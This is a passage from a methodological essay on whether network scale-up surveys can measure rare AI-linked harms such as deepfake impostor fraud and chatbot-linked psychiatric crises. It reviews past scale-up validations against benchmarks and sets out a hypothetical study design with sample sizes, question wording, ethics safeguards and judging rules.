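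Health records could more easily rule out a large effect. With 30 first episodes of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, a region of 1.4 million would normally have about 420. If chatbots caused another 1 in 10,000 people to have a first episode, the total would rise by a third, to 560, and psychiatrists would almost certainly notice. If they caused 1 in 100,000, the total would rise only to 434, which is within normal yearly variation. A scale-up survey could also look for the larger effect by asking each year about all psychotic episodes, without mentioning AI. Respondents would then need to know that a friend had been ill, but not whether a chatbot was the cause.

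## How scale-up estimates have compared with other counts

Nobody knows how many deepfake frauds or chatbot-linked crises there are, so we have to judge the method on groups that have also been counted another way. Some of these other counts, or benchmarks, are nearly exact, such as election results, but any figure for the number of drug users in a city is uncertain and may not be much more reliable than the scale-up estimate.

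### Groups of known size

The easiest test is to ask about a group of known size and check whether the estimate matches, as Alexander did with twins and people named Michael. Salganik, Fazito and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Network Scale-up Estimates for Groups Most at Risk of HIV/AIDS*, tried this with 20 groups in a 2010 survey of 500 adults in Curitiba. The groups included women who had given birth in the past year, students at public universities and city employees. Most of the estimates were fairly close to the true figures, but the method tended to overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones.

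The margins of error were much less reliable. The 95% intervals contained the true size for only 25% of the groups. Salganik and colleagues suspect that other methods have the same problem, which usually goes unnoticed because those methods have no built-in check.

This test is easier to pass than it looks, because some errors cancel out. If every respondent forgot half the people they knew in every group, their networks would appear half their real size, and the estimate for each group would still be correct. Researchers can also improve the fit by choosing which groups to keep. Habecker, Dombrowski and Khan (2015), in *Improving the Network Scale-Up Estimator*, proposed repeatedly checking the estimates for known groups and discarding the groups that perform badly. This may give better network sizes, but the remaining groups will fit well whether or not the estimate for the hidden group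 is accurate.

The test groups are also unlike most AI harms. Few people hide a new baby or a job with the city, but they might hide that an AI system harmed them. The first names that statisticians recommend as probe groups each cover 0.1% to 0.2% of the population. A harm that affects 1 person in 10,000 is 10 to 20 times rarer, so we can't infer from good results for the names how well the method would measure it.

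Lubbers and colleagues describe a study that compared how many Facebook friends with a given first name each user remembered with how many that user actually had. People with smaller networks remembered more accurately. If this also holds offline, errors in estimated network size will depend on the network's actual size.

Spain's 2023 general election provides the most trustworthy benchmark. In a pre-election survey, about 200 people said how many of their acquaintances intended to vote for each party. *Robust Network Scale-up Method Estimators* reports that a simple average of the respondents' proportions put the Socialists at 27.0%, the left-wing alliance Sumar at 15.2% and the conservative People's Party at 32.1%. They won about 31.7%, 12.3% and 33.1% of the national vote. The standard pooled estimator put the Socialists at 20.6%, much further from their result. The paper compares its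 estimates with different figures, such as 40.2% for the People's Party, which don't match the national vote. Using those figures, the simple average's largest error is 8 percentage points instead of 5. Either way, the results are fairly good for such a small survey, but even Sumar's voters were more than 1,000 times as common as a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000.

### Drug users in two cities

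Salganik and colleagues also asked the 500 residents of Curitiba how many heavy drug users they knew. A heavy user was someone who had taken illegal drugs other than marijuana more than 25 times in the past six months. The team compared the results with three estimates from other methods:

| Method | Data | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct survey, 2004 | About 1,000 residents, on their own cocaine use | 0.3% | 0–0.7% |
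| Direct survey, 2010 | 500 residents, on their own drug use | 0.6% | 0–1.6% |
| Multiplier | Clinic records and 303 drug users | 0.6% | 0.3–3.2% |
| Basic scale-up | The same 500 residents, on their acquaintances | 3.3% | 2.7–4.1% |
| Generalised scale-up | The 500 residents and the 303 drug users | 6.3% | 4.5–8.0% |

The multiplier method divides the number of group members in an official record by the share of the group who say they are in it. A treatment programme had 423 heavy drug users enrolled, an estimated 3.7% of all heavy users in the city, which gives a total of roughly 11,500.

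The generalised estimate is about ten times the multiplier estimate, but the benchmarks may be too low. Studies that compare survey answers with drug tests find that many users deny taking drugs, and household surveys have trouble reaching heavy users. Richer users probably avoided both the free clinic and the team's study, which offered payments too small to attract them. The multiplier method would then miss them completely. The agreement between the direct and multiplier estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, since both could be missing most users.

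The scale-up estimates may also be too high. The 500 residents reported knowing 3,075 heavy users, or about six each, and some of these people may have used drugs only occasionally. In an earlier Brazilian survey, almost half of respondents thought someone who had used marijuana once or twice in their life was at severe risk. Interviewers may also have shortened the long question to something like "How many people do you know that use drugs?" The team found no evidence of this, and leaving out any one of the nine interviewers made little difference to the results.

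If the direct estimate of 0.6% is correct, about nine in ten of the reports behind the generalised estimate are wrong. If the generalised estimate is correct, the direct survey missed nine in ten heavy users. It is more plausible that both estimates contain smaller errors. If only a third of the reports were correct, the generalised estimate would fall to 2.1%, and if the direct survey found 30% of heavy users, the true rate would be 2%. The data don't show whether this happened.

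In the Chinese city of Taiyuan, the scale-up estimate was below the national benchmark. *Further Exploring the Public Health Implications of the Network Scale-Up Method* estimated in 2021 that the city had 585 people who injected drugs, or 1,242 after correcting for visibility and network size. The corrected figure was 0.044% of adults aged 15 to 64, compared with a national estimate of 0.25%. That benchmark is poor because it dates from 2008 and most people who inject drugs in China live in seven other provinces. The survey also has a weakness, since interviewers reached nearly everyone through their workplaces and may have missed many of the people most likely to know someone who injects drugs.

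### Reporting on closer ties

Researchers could reduce the number of hidden cases by asking only about people the respondent knows fairly well. A 2011 survey experiment in Rwanda, described in *Quantity Versus Quality*, tested this idea by randomly assigning respondents to answer questions about either their acquaintances in general or people with whom they had shared a meal or drink in the past 12 months. According to the DHS Program's report on the survey, 4,669 people aged 15 and over took part, with a response rate of about 98%.

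The meal version of the survey collected less information but produced more accurate estimates. The comparison was well designed because researchers randomly assigned respondents to each version. However, they could measure accuracy only for groups of known size. For four groups at risk of HIV, including sex workers and people who inject drugs, the survey gave higher figures than earlier Rwandan studies but lower ones than international benchmarks. These groups have no reliable count, so researchers cannot tell whether the new figures were better.

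Lubbers and colleagues think that stricter definitions work best for larger groups and for groups whose membership is mainly known to people close to them. Chatbot-linked crises meet the second condition but probably not the first. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has a crisis each year. Each has 600 acquaintances, of whom 5% know about both the crisis and the chatbot, and 60 people they have shared a meal with, of whom 30% know:

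| Tie definition | People who know about each case | Reports from 2,000 interviews | Basic estimate as a share of the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquaintance | 30 | 6 | 5% |
| Shared a meal in the past year | 18 | 3.6 | 30% |

Counting only people who have shared a meal with the victim, rather than all acquaintances, makes the estimate six times less biased. But with only about four reports, chance alone gives the estimate a ninefold range. The stricter definition can never produce more correct reports than the broader one, because everyone who has shared a meal with the victim is also an acquaintance.

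An even narrower definition counts only contacts from the previous day. *Using an Online Sample to Estimate the Size of an Offline Population* randomly assigned people to report on those they had eaten with or those they had talked to the day before. Respondents can count these people directly, so the survey doesn't need probe groups. But if each respondent talks to ten people a day, 2,000 interviews cover only 20,000 people, who would include about two victims if the harm affects one person in 10,000.

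### Abortion in Uganda and Ethiopia

Abortion suits the method because women often deny having had one when surveyed directly. Sully and colleagues (2020) used a 2018 survey in which 2,161 people in Uganda and 3,755 in Ethiopia were asked about 15 groups. They became sceptical of the method, and Lubbers and colleagues count them among its critics.

Scale-up estimates of Uganda's abortion rate ranged from half to three times the rate other research suggests, depending on how researchers corrected for hidden abortions. That range is too wide to be useful. The comparison rate is also an estimate, because Uganda restricts abortion and has no complete record of how many take place.

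### Illness and death

During the Covid-19 pandemic, while official counts lagged, researchers could use online questionnaires to ask respondents about their contacts. According to Lubbers and colleagues, the resulting estimates of cases and deaths were timely, though that doesn't mean they were accurate.

In the British survey of January 2023, the usual estimate of illness was less than twice the official figure, but the estimates of hospital cases and deaths were far too high. The percentages in *Robust Network Scale-up Method Estimators* imply that only about 200 people took part, so the survey covered 3,000 of their contacts. At the official rates, about one of these contacts should have been in hospital with Covid-19 in the past month, and most likely none should have died of it. A survey this small could not have measured the death rate even if every answer had been honest. Respondents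 reported about 200 hospital cases and 170 deaths.

Discarding suspicious answers helps, but researchers have to decide how strictly to filter. One filter that an earlier team applied to similar data removes up to half of the responses.

In *The Network Survival Method for Estimating Adult Mortality*, Feehan, Mahy and Salganik (2017) introduced a method that estimates death rates from people's reports about their acquaintances, and tried it out in the Rwandan survey. They acknowledge that the study can't fully assess the method because Rwanda lacks high-quality death records. They add that researchers can usually test a method either in the conditions it is meant for or in a place with good records, but rarely both. The same is true of AI harms. For example, crashes of self-driving cars have fairly good records, so no scale-up survey is needed to count them.

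The network survival method came close to official records in Brazil, but the British survey failed to measure deaths that were probably just as well known to friends and family, so visibility doesn't explain the difference. Part of the explanation is that the network survival method counts deaths from any cause. Roughly 6 in 1,000 Brazilians die each year, more than 100 times the share of Britons who died of Covid-19 in the month before the survey, so a few false reports distort the Brazilian estimate much less.

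### The case for other methods

In their 2010 guidelines, the World Health Organization and the United Nations' HIV/AIDS programme praised the convenience of the network scale-up method but called it "under-development", Laga and colleagues report. Rwanda, which had hosted the experiment with meals and acquaintances, used three-source capture-recapture to count sex workers in 2018, according to Rwanda Biomedical Centre's *Female Sex Workers Population Size Estimation, Rwanda 2018* (2020). *Estimation of the Population Size of Street- and Venue-Based Female Sex Workers* used the same approach there in 2022.

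Capture-recapture estimates the size of a group from the overlap between lists of its members. If the police have a list of 400 fraud victims, a helpline has a list of 300, and 120 people are on both, the estimated total is 400 × 300 ÷ 120, or 1,000.

The main argument for capture-recapture and the multiplier method is that they don't depend on what friends and relatives know. A woman who sells sex knows that she does, as does a clinic that treats her for related problems, but a scale-up survey has to rely on people like her cousin, who may not. The two methods also don't require estimating anyone's network size. Lubbers and colleagues acknowledge that they may be more precise and need fewer assumptions about how people behave.

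Neither method can count people who avoid every source of data. In the example above, there might really be 2,000 victims, half of whom would never contact the police or a helpline. The lists would be the same, and the estimate would still be 1,000. A third list lets analysts check whether people on one list are unusually likely to be on another, but it won't reveal people who would never appear on any list.

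These methods could be useful for estimating deepfake fraud. The earlier calculation, which divided complaints to the FBI by the share of victims who complain, was a multiplier estimate. Its main weakness was that nobody had measured that share for deepfake victims. Capture-recapture would require police and banks to match their records person by person and to record whether each scam used AI. For chatbot-linked crises, the lists these methods need barely exist because most hospitals and helplines don't routinely ask about chatbots.

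### Did the critics test the right version?

Lubbers and colleagues complain that critics judged early estimators and weak surveys, and they give several examples. One simulation that found bias in a newer statistical model estimated respondents' network sizes from a single probe group, although the usual advice is to use at least 20. A review that compared the method with its rivals also included estimates based on social media, which use a different technique. The surveys in Uganda and Ethiopia asked about only 15 groups in total.

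Weak surveys don't explain all of the criticism, though. Lubbers and colleagues also cite scepticism from the team behind the Ukrainian survey of 10,000 people, one of the largest scale-up surveys.

Correcting for known biases has also had mixed results. In Taiyuan, the correction brought the estimate closer to the benchmark. In Curitiba, it moved the estimate further away, from 5.5 times the multiplier figure to more than 10 times. In Uganda, the estimate went from half the benchmark to three times the benchmark. All three corrections raised the estimate because they allowed for hidden cases but not for false reports. If the basic estimate is already too high, this kind of correction makes it worse. However, if the Curitiba benchmark is too low, the correction there may have been an improvement.

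Newer statistical models might do better, but they also have weaknesses. According to *Robust Network Scale-up Method Estimators*, an earlier study found that the model by Maltiel and colleagues, which adjusts for several biases at once, is very sensitive to unusual data. Many tests of newer models use simulated populations, where researchers know the true answer but also decide how the respondents behave.

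The critics' preferred methods often have no reliable benchmark either. In Curitiba, nobody could tell whether the scale-up estimate or its rivals were more accurate. Salganik and colleagues therefore asked in 2011 for more studies that apply several methods to the same group, and warned that more scale-up surveys alone would not settle the question. Fifteen years later, Lubbers and colleagues still call for a comparison of the best current version with the alternatives, and they give no example of one. They are right that the newer versions have not been tested fairly, but until someone does this, there is little reason to trust those versions to measure a harm that nobody can count another way.

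### Where AI harms fit

The table shows each scale-up estimate divided by its benchmark, so a value of 1 is a perfect match:

| What respondents reported on | Basic estimate | Corrected estimate | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for Spain's four main parties | 0.9–1.2 | – | Very good: national election results |
| Deaths from any cause, Brazil | Close to 1 | – | Good: death records |
| Covid-19 illness, UK | 1.8 | – | Good: official statistics |
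| Covid-19 hospital cases, UK | 150 | – | Good: official statistics |
| Covid-19 deaths, UK | 1,200 | – | Good: official statistics |
| Heavy drug users, Curitiba | 5.5 | 10.5 | Poor: probably misses many users |
| People who inject drugs, Taiyuan | 0.08 | 0.18 | Poor: old and national |
| Abortions, Uganda | 0.5 | 3 | Fair: indirect estimates |

The method did best with common events that friends usually know about and can easily recognise, such as deaths from any cause. Covid-19 deaths were just as easy to recognise but much rarer, and false answers outnumbered the real cases. Heavy drug use was well known to users' acquaintances, but few could have known whether someone had taken drugs more than 25 times in six months. Abortion is clearly defined, but most women keep it secret. This pattern is only suggestive, because there were so few tests and several of the benchmarks were poor, but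 it fits the method's known biases.

Deepfake fraud most resembles abortion, because losing money is also a clear event that people tell few others about. Many victims also never learn that the scammer used AI. A basic scale-up estimate would therefore probably be too low, unless respondents often mistook ordinary scams for deepfake fraud. If only 1 person in 10,000 is a victim, even a small number of such mistakes could make the estimate too high.

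Surveys of chatbot-linked crises would face the problems seen with both heavy drug use and abortion. The estimate could be too high if respondents count a friend who merely talks to ChatGPT too much, or too low if families don't know that a relative's breakdown involved a chatbot. Past comparisons don't show which error would be larger. Asking about psychiatric hospital admissions or suicides would give respondents a clearer event to report, but most still wouldn't know whether a chatbot was involved.

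Sexual deepfakes that spread through a school are better suited to the scale-up method, because pupils know the images exist, usually know whom they show, and can recognise the harm without judging anyone's mental state.

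## Designing a survey that would test the method on AI harms

To test whether scale-up surveys can measure AI harms, researchers would have to run them alongside incident reports and direct measurement for the same harms in the same year, then compare the results with good records. The study below is hypothetical, and its rates and thresholds are illustrative. It covers only adults and asks about two events: losing money to an impostor who sounded or looked like a real person, and receiving emergency psychiatric care after heavy chatbot use.

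| Part | Who or what it covers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| General survey | 3,000 adults | Scale-up estimates |
| Second sample | 200 fraud victims and 200 former patients | How many people know about each case |
| Direct survey | 20,000 other adults | Benchmark for more common versions of both events |
| Records | Banks and a random sample of hospitals | Benchmark for the two rare events |

### Turning incident reports into definitions

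Incident databases are the best place to learn what the harms look like, though they can't show how common they are. Researchers could take 100 recent incidents and note what each victim saw or heard, how they were harmed and who found out. They would then write a definition that a victim's acquaintance could apply.

Reading real cases would also show what a definition leaves out. The scammers who used AI-made pictures of missing dogs didn't imitate a person, so they wouldn't count. A suicide that happened before anyone called a doctor wouldn't count either, so researchers would have to describe the second result as a rate of crises that reached emergency care.

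Two people would then separately apply the draft definition to another 100 incidents. If they often disagree with each other even after reading the full reports, respondents who heard about an incident secondhand will apply the definition even less reliably.

### Writing the questions

The survey needs one definition of knowing someone for all its questions. The Prevalence Reduction Innovation Forum's *Network Scale-Up Method*, a short guide from the University of Georgia, warns that a broad definition adds bias and a narrow one can reduce precision. In Rwanda, a definition based on sharing a meal worked better than one based on acquaintance, but it would produce too few reports of events this rare. The study would use the usual definition, based on contact in the past two years, which Feehan and Salganik say most scale-up studies have adopted with slight variations. Respondents would not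 count themselves. They would count anyone who met the definition but has since died, because excluding these people would leave out some of the worst cases.

The main questions could read:

1. Do you know any adult who, in the past 12 months, lost money to an impostor who sounded or looked like a real person on a call or in a video? If yes, how many?
2. Do you know any adult who, in the past 12 months, received emergency care for a mental health crisis? If yes, how many?
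3. How many of those people had been talking to an AI chatbot for several hours a day in the weeks before? How many had not, and for how many don't you know?

The first two questions don't mention AI, and neither would the invitation, as in the Astral Codex Ten survey. The fraud count would include a few cases involving human mimics, so the survey would include a follow-up question about what, if anything, made the victim suspect AI.

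The "don't know" answers to the third question are useful because they show how often people can't tell whether an acquaintance who received emergency care had been using a chatbot heavily. If 1 adult in 200 received emergency care and 30% of their acquaintances knew, 3,000 respondents with 600 acquaintances each would report about 2,700 emergencies. If they answered "don't know" for 2,000 of these, respondents would be unable to tell in about 74% of the emergencies they had heard about.

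The survey would first ask whether respondents know anyone affected, and would ask how many only if they say yes. Lubbers and colleagues call this approach a promising middle ground between yes-or-no answers and full counts. Most people would answer no to the fraud question and move on. The few who say yes would give a count, which researchers need to detect clustering, then explain how they found out and briefly describe each case. Lubbers and colleagues also cite a study in which cards showing the definition and typical settings, such as family and work, helped people remember acquaintances and answer consistently.

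To check for false reports, the survey would include a question about an invented chatbot and one about a rare event that hospitals count, such as receiving an organ transplant.

### Choosing the names

To estimate network size, interviewers would ask respondents how many people they know with each of 20 first names. McCormick and Zheng recommend names that each belong to 0.1% to 0.2% of the population, because respondents recall these most accurately and know, on average, about one person with each name. They also advise against names with common nicknames, since someone who knows a man only as Bill may not count him as a William.

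Researchers can combine names from different periods so that the people with those names match the population in age. McCormick and Zheng give the example of Walter, Bruce and Kyle, which were about equally popular overall but peaked in the early, middle and late twentieth century.

Other advice favours larger groups. Lubbers and colleagues cite a recommendation of 1% to 2.5%, which avoids too many answers of zero, and the Prevalence Reduction Innovation Forum suggests about 5%. Rarer names seem better here, because most people forget members of large groups, and averaging across respondents doesn't remove that error. Averaging does reduce the random error that comes from using rarer names. Twenty names that together cover 3% of adults would give a standard error of about 140 for someone who knows 600 people, but across 3,000 respondents this random error shrinks to less than 1%.

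### How many people to interview

Suppose each event affects 1 adult in 10,000 a year, respondents know 600 people each, and 30% of a victim's acquaintances know what happened. The expected number of reports for each event is:

3,000 × 600 × 0.0001 × 0.3 = 54

The estimate has a relative standard error of about 14% from chance alone, or 19% if clustering doubles the variance. Researchers who asked people only about themselves would need about 540,000 respondents to find 54 victims.

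Josephs, Feehan and Crawford (2021), in *A sample size heuristic for network scale-up studies*, provide a general guideline. For a 95% margin of error in a large population, it comes to:

respondents = (1.96 ÷ margin)² ÷ (rate × network size)

The guideline assumes that respondents know about every case. To allow for hidden cases, researchers can multiply the rate by visibility, which gives these sample sizes for a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000:

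| Visibility | Margin of 10% | Margin of 20% | Margin of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,400 | 1,600 | 710 |
| 30% | 21,300 | 5,300 | 2,400 |
| 5% | 128,000 | 32,000 | 14,200 |
| 1% | 640,000 | 160,000 | 71,000 |

All these sample sizes double if clustering doubles the variance. Researchers who ignored visibility would plan 6,400 interviews for a 10% margin of error. If visibility were 30%, their actual margin would be 18%, even without clustering.

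The assumed visibility of 30% is optimistic, since the earlier calculations suggested closer to 5% for chatbot-linked crises and less than 1% for most fraud. At 5%, the planned 3,000 interviews would produce only nine reports. Researchers should measure visibility before paying for the main survey, and enlarge or cancel the survey if fewer than about 30 people know about the average case.

Josephs and colleagues applied their guideline to seven published studies, taking each study's own estimate as the true group size. Six had interviewed more people than they needed for a margin of 10%. The seventh, a survey of heroin use in Nebraska, had 550 respondents and needed 3,383. Heroin users were the rarest group, at about 1 in 5,100 people, so that survey is the closest of the seven to a survey of the AI harms considered here.

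Josephs and colleagues warn that reporting errors can outweigh sampling error even if researchers interview nearly everyone. In *Error Bounds for the Network Scale-Up Method*, Díaz-Aranda, Champati and colleagues (2024) use an invented example to prove that the shape of the network can also make a complete survey misleading. In the example, 1,000 people all know one another. Each also has one friend whom nobody else knows, and all 1,000 share one more friend. If the shared friend is the only victim, each of the 1,000 reports one victim. They give the same answers if the shared friend is unharmed and all the separate friends are victims, so the survey can't distinguish a true total of 1 from one of 1,000.

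Real networks are much easier to work with. For networks in which people's acquaintances are a random selection, Díaz-Aranda and colleagues derive a limit on the chance of a large error. With 54 expected reports and accurate answers from everyone, the pooled estimate of visible cases has at most about a 4% chance of being wrong by more than a factor of 1.5. Their error bounds are also smaller for pooling than for averaging respondents' proportions, so the study would use pooling for its main result.

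Respondents may report a victim they know only from the news, which is a realistic version of the hermit case. Asking whether the victim also knows the respondent would exclude most of these reports.

Researchers would need a sample that represents all adults. One practical route is to use a panel recruited by random sampling, as Ipsos did when it interviewed 2,178 people for *Public attitudes to cyber crime and fraud*, a British government survey. But that survey covered only ages 16 to 75, so a study of voice-clone fraud would have to add older people, probably by telephone.

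### Detecting a change from one year to the next

If researchers repeated the survey a year later with 3,000 new respondents, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 60% in the number of reports. With clustering, the rise would have to be about 95%. To detect a rise of 25%, they would need about 16,000 respondents each year, or 32,000 with clustering.

*Nowcasting Temporal Trends Using Indirect Surveys*, by Srivastava, Ramírez and colleagues, explains how repeated surveys can track changes in a harm without measuring anyone's network size. The average answer equals the rate of the harm multiplied by the number of people whose status a respondent knows and would report. If that number stays the same, the answers rise and fall with the harm. Srivastava and colleagues tested the approach on 18 months of American COVID-19 data and found that it tracked cases better than direct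 questions did.

They support the assumption of a constant number with research on social networks and survey data on household size. This is reasonable evidence that networks stay about the same size, but it doesn't show that friends remain equally likely to hear about a new and embarrassing harm. If visibility rose from 30% to 50% after a year of news stories, the expected number of reports would rise from 54 to 90 even if the number of victims stayed the same.

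Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from internet searches, had a similar problem. According to *Forecasting and nowcasting*, Google appears to have begun suggesting related terms in 2011 to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. The suggestions led to more health searches, and the system overestimated flu.

Researchers could guard against this by measuring visibility again each year, but each new measurement has its own sampling error. With clustering and 200 victims in each year's second sample, the harm would have to rise to about 2.2 times its earlier level for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. That might be enough to detect a new kind of fraud that spreads quickly, but the study would miss most ordinary yearly changes.

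### Finding people who were harmed

The generalised scale-up method requires the second sample. Each respondent in it would report how many people with each of the same 20 names know what happened to the respondent.

Banks could sample victims at random from customers whose losses they had confirmed, and hospitals could do the same with former patients, which would avoid referral chains. But everyone on a bank's list has told the bank, and they may also have told more friends than victims who didn't report. Researchers could check this by asking the same questions of victims of any kind of impersonation fraud found in the direct survey. If those who never told their bank had also told far fewer friends, the bank sample would overstate visibility.

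The Prevalence Reduction Innovation Forum suggests a cheaper correction, in which ordinary respondents say what percentage of their acquaintances know a fact about them, such as their level of education. This would help little here, because people have no reason to hide their education, as they might with an AI harm.

Victims are likely to differ widely in how many people know about the harm they suffered. If the standard deviation of that number is one and a half times its average, surveying 200 victims would give a relative standard error of about 11%. Combining this with the 19% error from the general survey gives a total of 22%. A corrected estimate of 1 in 10,000 would then have an uncertainty range of about 1 in 15,400 to 1 in 6,500.

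If only six people know about each case, 200 victims would mention about 36 people who have one of the names the survey asks about and who know what happened. That is too few to rely on alone, so the survey should also ask victims to list everyone they have told.

### Limits on asking about other people's crises

Respondents describe people who have no chance to consent, such as a cousin who had a breakdown, so interviewers should never ask for names, addresses or exact dates. Even a short description may identify someone if the event is rare, so researchers should store the descriptions separately, delete them after coding, and publish only totals large enough to hide individuals.

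They also shouldn't try to verify a report by contacting the person it concerns. The call could reveal that a friend had talked about them, or disclose a hospital stay to someone else in the household. Without this check, some uncertainty about false reports will remain.

Former patients need more protection than fraud victims. The hospital should make the first contact, after a clinician has judged that the person is well enough to decide whether to take part, and the researchers should learn the names only of those who agree. Some former patients will find it painful to work out which friends know what happened to them. They should be free to skip any question, and interviewers need training and a plan for someone who becomes distressed or suicidal. Respondents to the general survey need similar support, because one may be describing a brother's suicide attempt.

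An unexpected call inviting fraud victims to a study about the money they lost would sound like a follow-up scam. The bank should write to them first and tell them to check that the study is real by calling the number on their bank card.

### Benchmarks

For one year, banks would use the survey's wording to record every confirmed payment to an impostor who sounded or looked like a real person. This count would miss victims who never told their bank, so researchers would use the direct survey of 20,000 adults to estimate the share who did. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the survey would find only about two victims of this kind. But if 1 adult in 200 lost money to any kind of impostor, it would find about 100 of them. If 40 of those had told their bank, researchers would divide the banks' count by 0.4, with a margin of error of about 24%. This assumes that victims of an imitated voice or face tell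 their bank as often as other victims of impersonation do.

A direct survey of this size is realistic. The polling firm Roy Morgan interviewed 10,593 people online for the Australian cybercrime survey. They were all computer users, but anyone with a telephone can receive a call from a cloned voice, so this study would need to include people who are never online. It could also draw on work by Breen and colleagues, who studied questions about other people's experiences in a large cybercrime survey.

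The 20,000 interviews would test the answers about psychiatric emergencies in the same way. If the scale-up estimate is wrong for psychiatric emergencies overall, researchers have little reason to trust it for the few that involve a chatbot. Buck and Maheux's 1,003 respondents would be far too few for this test, since only about five would have needed emergency care.

For the rare event, hospitals would ask every adult who received emergency psychiatric care about chatbot use. If the event happens to 1 in 10,000 adults, a random sample of hospitals serving 2 million adults should record about 200 cases. Some patients will be too ill to answer or will hide their use, so staff should ask relatives where the patient allows it.

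### Rules for judging the results

Researchers should publish their rules for judging the results before they see any data, because otherwise each side could explain away a bad result. They would judge the two harms separately, since success with hospital-treated crises wouldn't show that the method can count fraud.

| Result for one harm | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| The corrected scale-up estimate is within a factor of two of the records, and the checks find few false reports | Scale-up surveys |
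| The estimate is off by more than a factor of two, or fewer than 30 people know about the average case, while the direct survey and the records agree on the more common event | Direct measurement |
| Over at least three years, reports grow at nearly the same rate as the recorded cases, and scale-up estimates don't | Incident reports, for trends only |
| The records and the direct survey differ by more than a factor of two on the more common event | None of them |

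The factor of two allows for chance error in both the estimate and the benchmark. With the margins calculated for fraud, an unbiased scale-up method would pass more than 99% of the time, and one that was wrong by a factor of three would pass about 5% of the time. With a stricter limit of 1.25, an unbiased method would fail more than a third of the time.

The rule for incident reports only works with large numbers of reports. Complaints to the police or banks could be numerous enough, but a database that gains a dozen chatbot cases a year is too small to show whether its growth matches that of the harm. Three years of data would give researchers two yearly changes to compare. At least one of those changes should include a burst of news coverage, because that is when reports are most likely to be misleading.
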